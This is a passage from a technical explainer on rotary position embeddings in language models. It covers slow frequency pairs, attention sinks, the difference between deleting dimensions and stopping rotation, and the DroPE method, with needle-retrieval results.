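The first condition is that the pair must not complete a turn within the context. In Llama-2-7B, only 18 of the 64 pairs (28%) are slow enough. Jonasson found that these contained 95% of the pairs with unusually long keys, counted across all heads. The figure was 97% in Phi-1, a small code model, and 92% in DeepSeek-V2-Lite. The condition on the angle held for 66% to 88% of the long pairs, although it allows only about a third of all angles.

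One head of Phi-1 attends to the last few tokens, and without its longest slow pair it would sometimes attend to distant ones as well. The pair also creates the head's attention sinks. Of more than 800 tokens, only the marker at the start of the text and the first line break have keys that align with the query in this pair, so the pair raises their attention scores and lowers those of all other tokens.

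This could also explain the damage that Jin and colleagues measured. Disrupting the largest entries in every head could remove many sinks at once, and heads with nothing to retrieve would then add irrelevant information to the residual stream. That would explain the broken output on film reviews better than the loss of specific facts from the prompt would. It can't fully explain Bayram's result in OLMo-2, because zeroing the same slow dimensions in other heads left recall intact. Inside the retrieval heads, though, the deletion might remove both the match with the passphrase and the offset that keeps attention to unrelated tokens low, and Bayram's test doesn't separate the two effects.

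### Stopping a rotation or deleting the dimension

Deleting slow dimensions destroys recall, yet stopping their rotation, as in p-RoPE, did no measurable harm to average prediction. The two findings can seem to conflict if both operations count as removing a frequency. For one pair, with query length |q|, key length |k| and starting angle A, they give different contributions to the score:

rotating: |q| |k| cos(A + rω)

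not rotating: |q| |k| cos(A)

deleted: 0

The 32 dimensions in Bayram's test are the 16 slowest-rotating pairs in OLMo-2. If the query and key are aligned before rotation, each pair still contributes at least 99.4% of its maximum at a distance of 2,048 tokens. It would contribute 100% without rotation and nothing if it were set to zero. A head can therefore depend on its slow dimensions without depending on their rotation.

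Stopping a pair's rotation has a larger effect at longer distances and for faster pairs. With a base of 10,000, the fastest of the 16 slowest pairs turns by about 2 radians over the same 2,048 tokens, so its contribution falls from 100% to −46%. Stopping that pair would change the score considerably, so a trained model needs some retraining if its slow pairs stop rotating.

The two experiments also change models at different times. A p-RoPE model trains from the start with some pairs unrotated, so it can organize its heads around them. Bayram deleted dimensions after training, so the model could not learn to make the match elsewhere. The deletion shows what the trained heads use, but it doesn't show what a model trained without those dimensions would need.

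### Dropping RoPE after pretraining

*Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (Gelberg, Eguchi and colleagues, 2025) describes DroPE, a method that trains a model with RoPE, removes the rotation from every pair in all layers, and then briefly continues training on texts of the original length. All query and key dimensions remain, and the model can still recover token order indirectly.

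They trained models with half a billion parameters on 16 billion tokens, using RoPE for the first 14 billion in the DroPE version. Its final perplexity matched that of a model with RoPE throughout. They then ran three needle tests on texts twice as long as those in training. The model had to retrieve needles for several keys, the needle for one specified key, or all the needles for one key:

| Model | Several keys | One specified key | All needles for one key |
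| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RoPE, unchanged | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| RoPE, extended with YaRN | 17.8% | 0.5% | 14.6% |
| No position encoding from the start | 9.2% | 36.2% | 21.4% |
| DroPE | 28.0% | 41.6% | 23.3% |

Retrieval therefore doesn't require rotation once a model has trained with it and then adjusted to its absence. At twice the training length, rotation seems to make retrieval worse. Gelberg and colleagues attribute this to the slow pairs, which in an unchanged RoPE model reach angles that never occurred in training. YaRN avoids these angles by slowing the slow pairs further, but that changes the scores in heads that match content, most of all for distant tokens. In their tests, a model with YaRN kept a low perplexity on longer texts but retrieved about as well as if the text were cut to the training length.

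Even DroPE failed in most trials. Retrieval was better in SmolLM, a 360-million-parameter model trained on far more text. DroPE scored 74.9% on a needle test with that model, compared with 48.3% for YaRN. For Llama-2-7B, Gelberg and colleagues report that DroPE averaged 26.1 on three long-text tasks, compared with 21.9 for the best method that kept RoPE.

If rotation isn't necessary in the end, it may mainly help training. Models trained without position encoding performed worse than RoPE models throughout training. Gelberg and colleagues prove one reason for this in the extreme case of a text that repeats a single token. Without position encoding, every key is identical, so every head spreads its attention evenly and its query and key weights receive no gradient. A rotary head can still prefer one distance over another. Real texts vary, but at the start of training the vectors for different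 tokens are nearly alike, so heads that attend to the current or previous token develop more slowly without RoPE.

SmolLM had trained on 600 billion tokens with RoPE. After DroPE removed the rotation, the model recovered over 95% of its original performance on standard benchmarks with fewer than 5 billion more tokens of training. This suggests that much of the content matching survives without rotation, because such fast recovery would be hard to explain if the model had to relearn how to match queries with keys from scratch.
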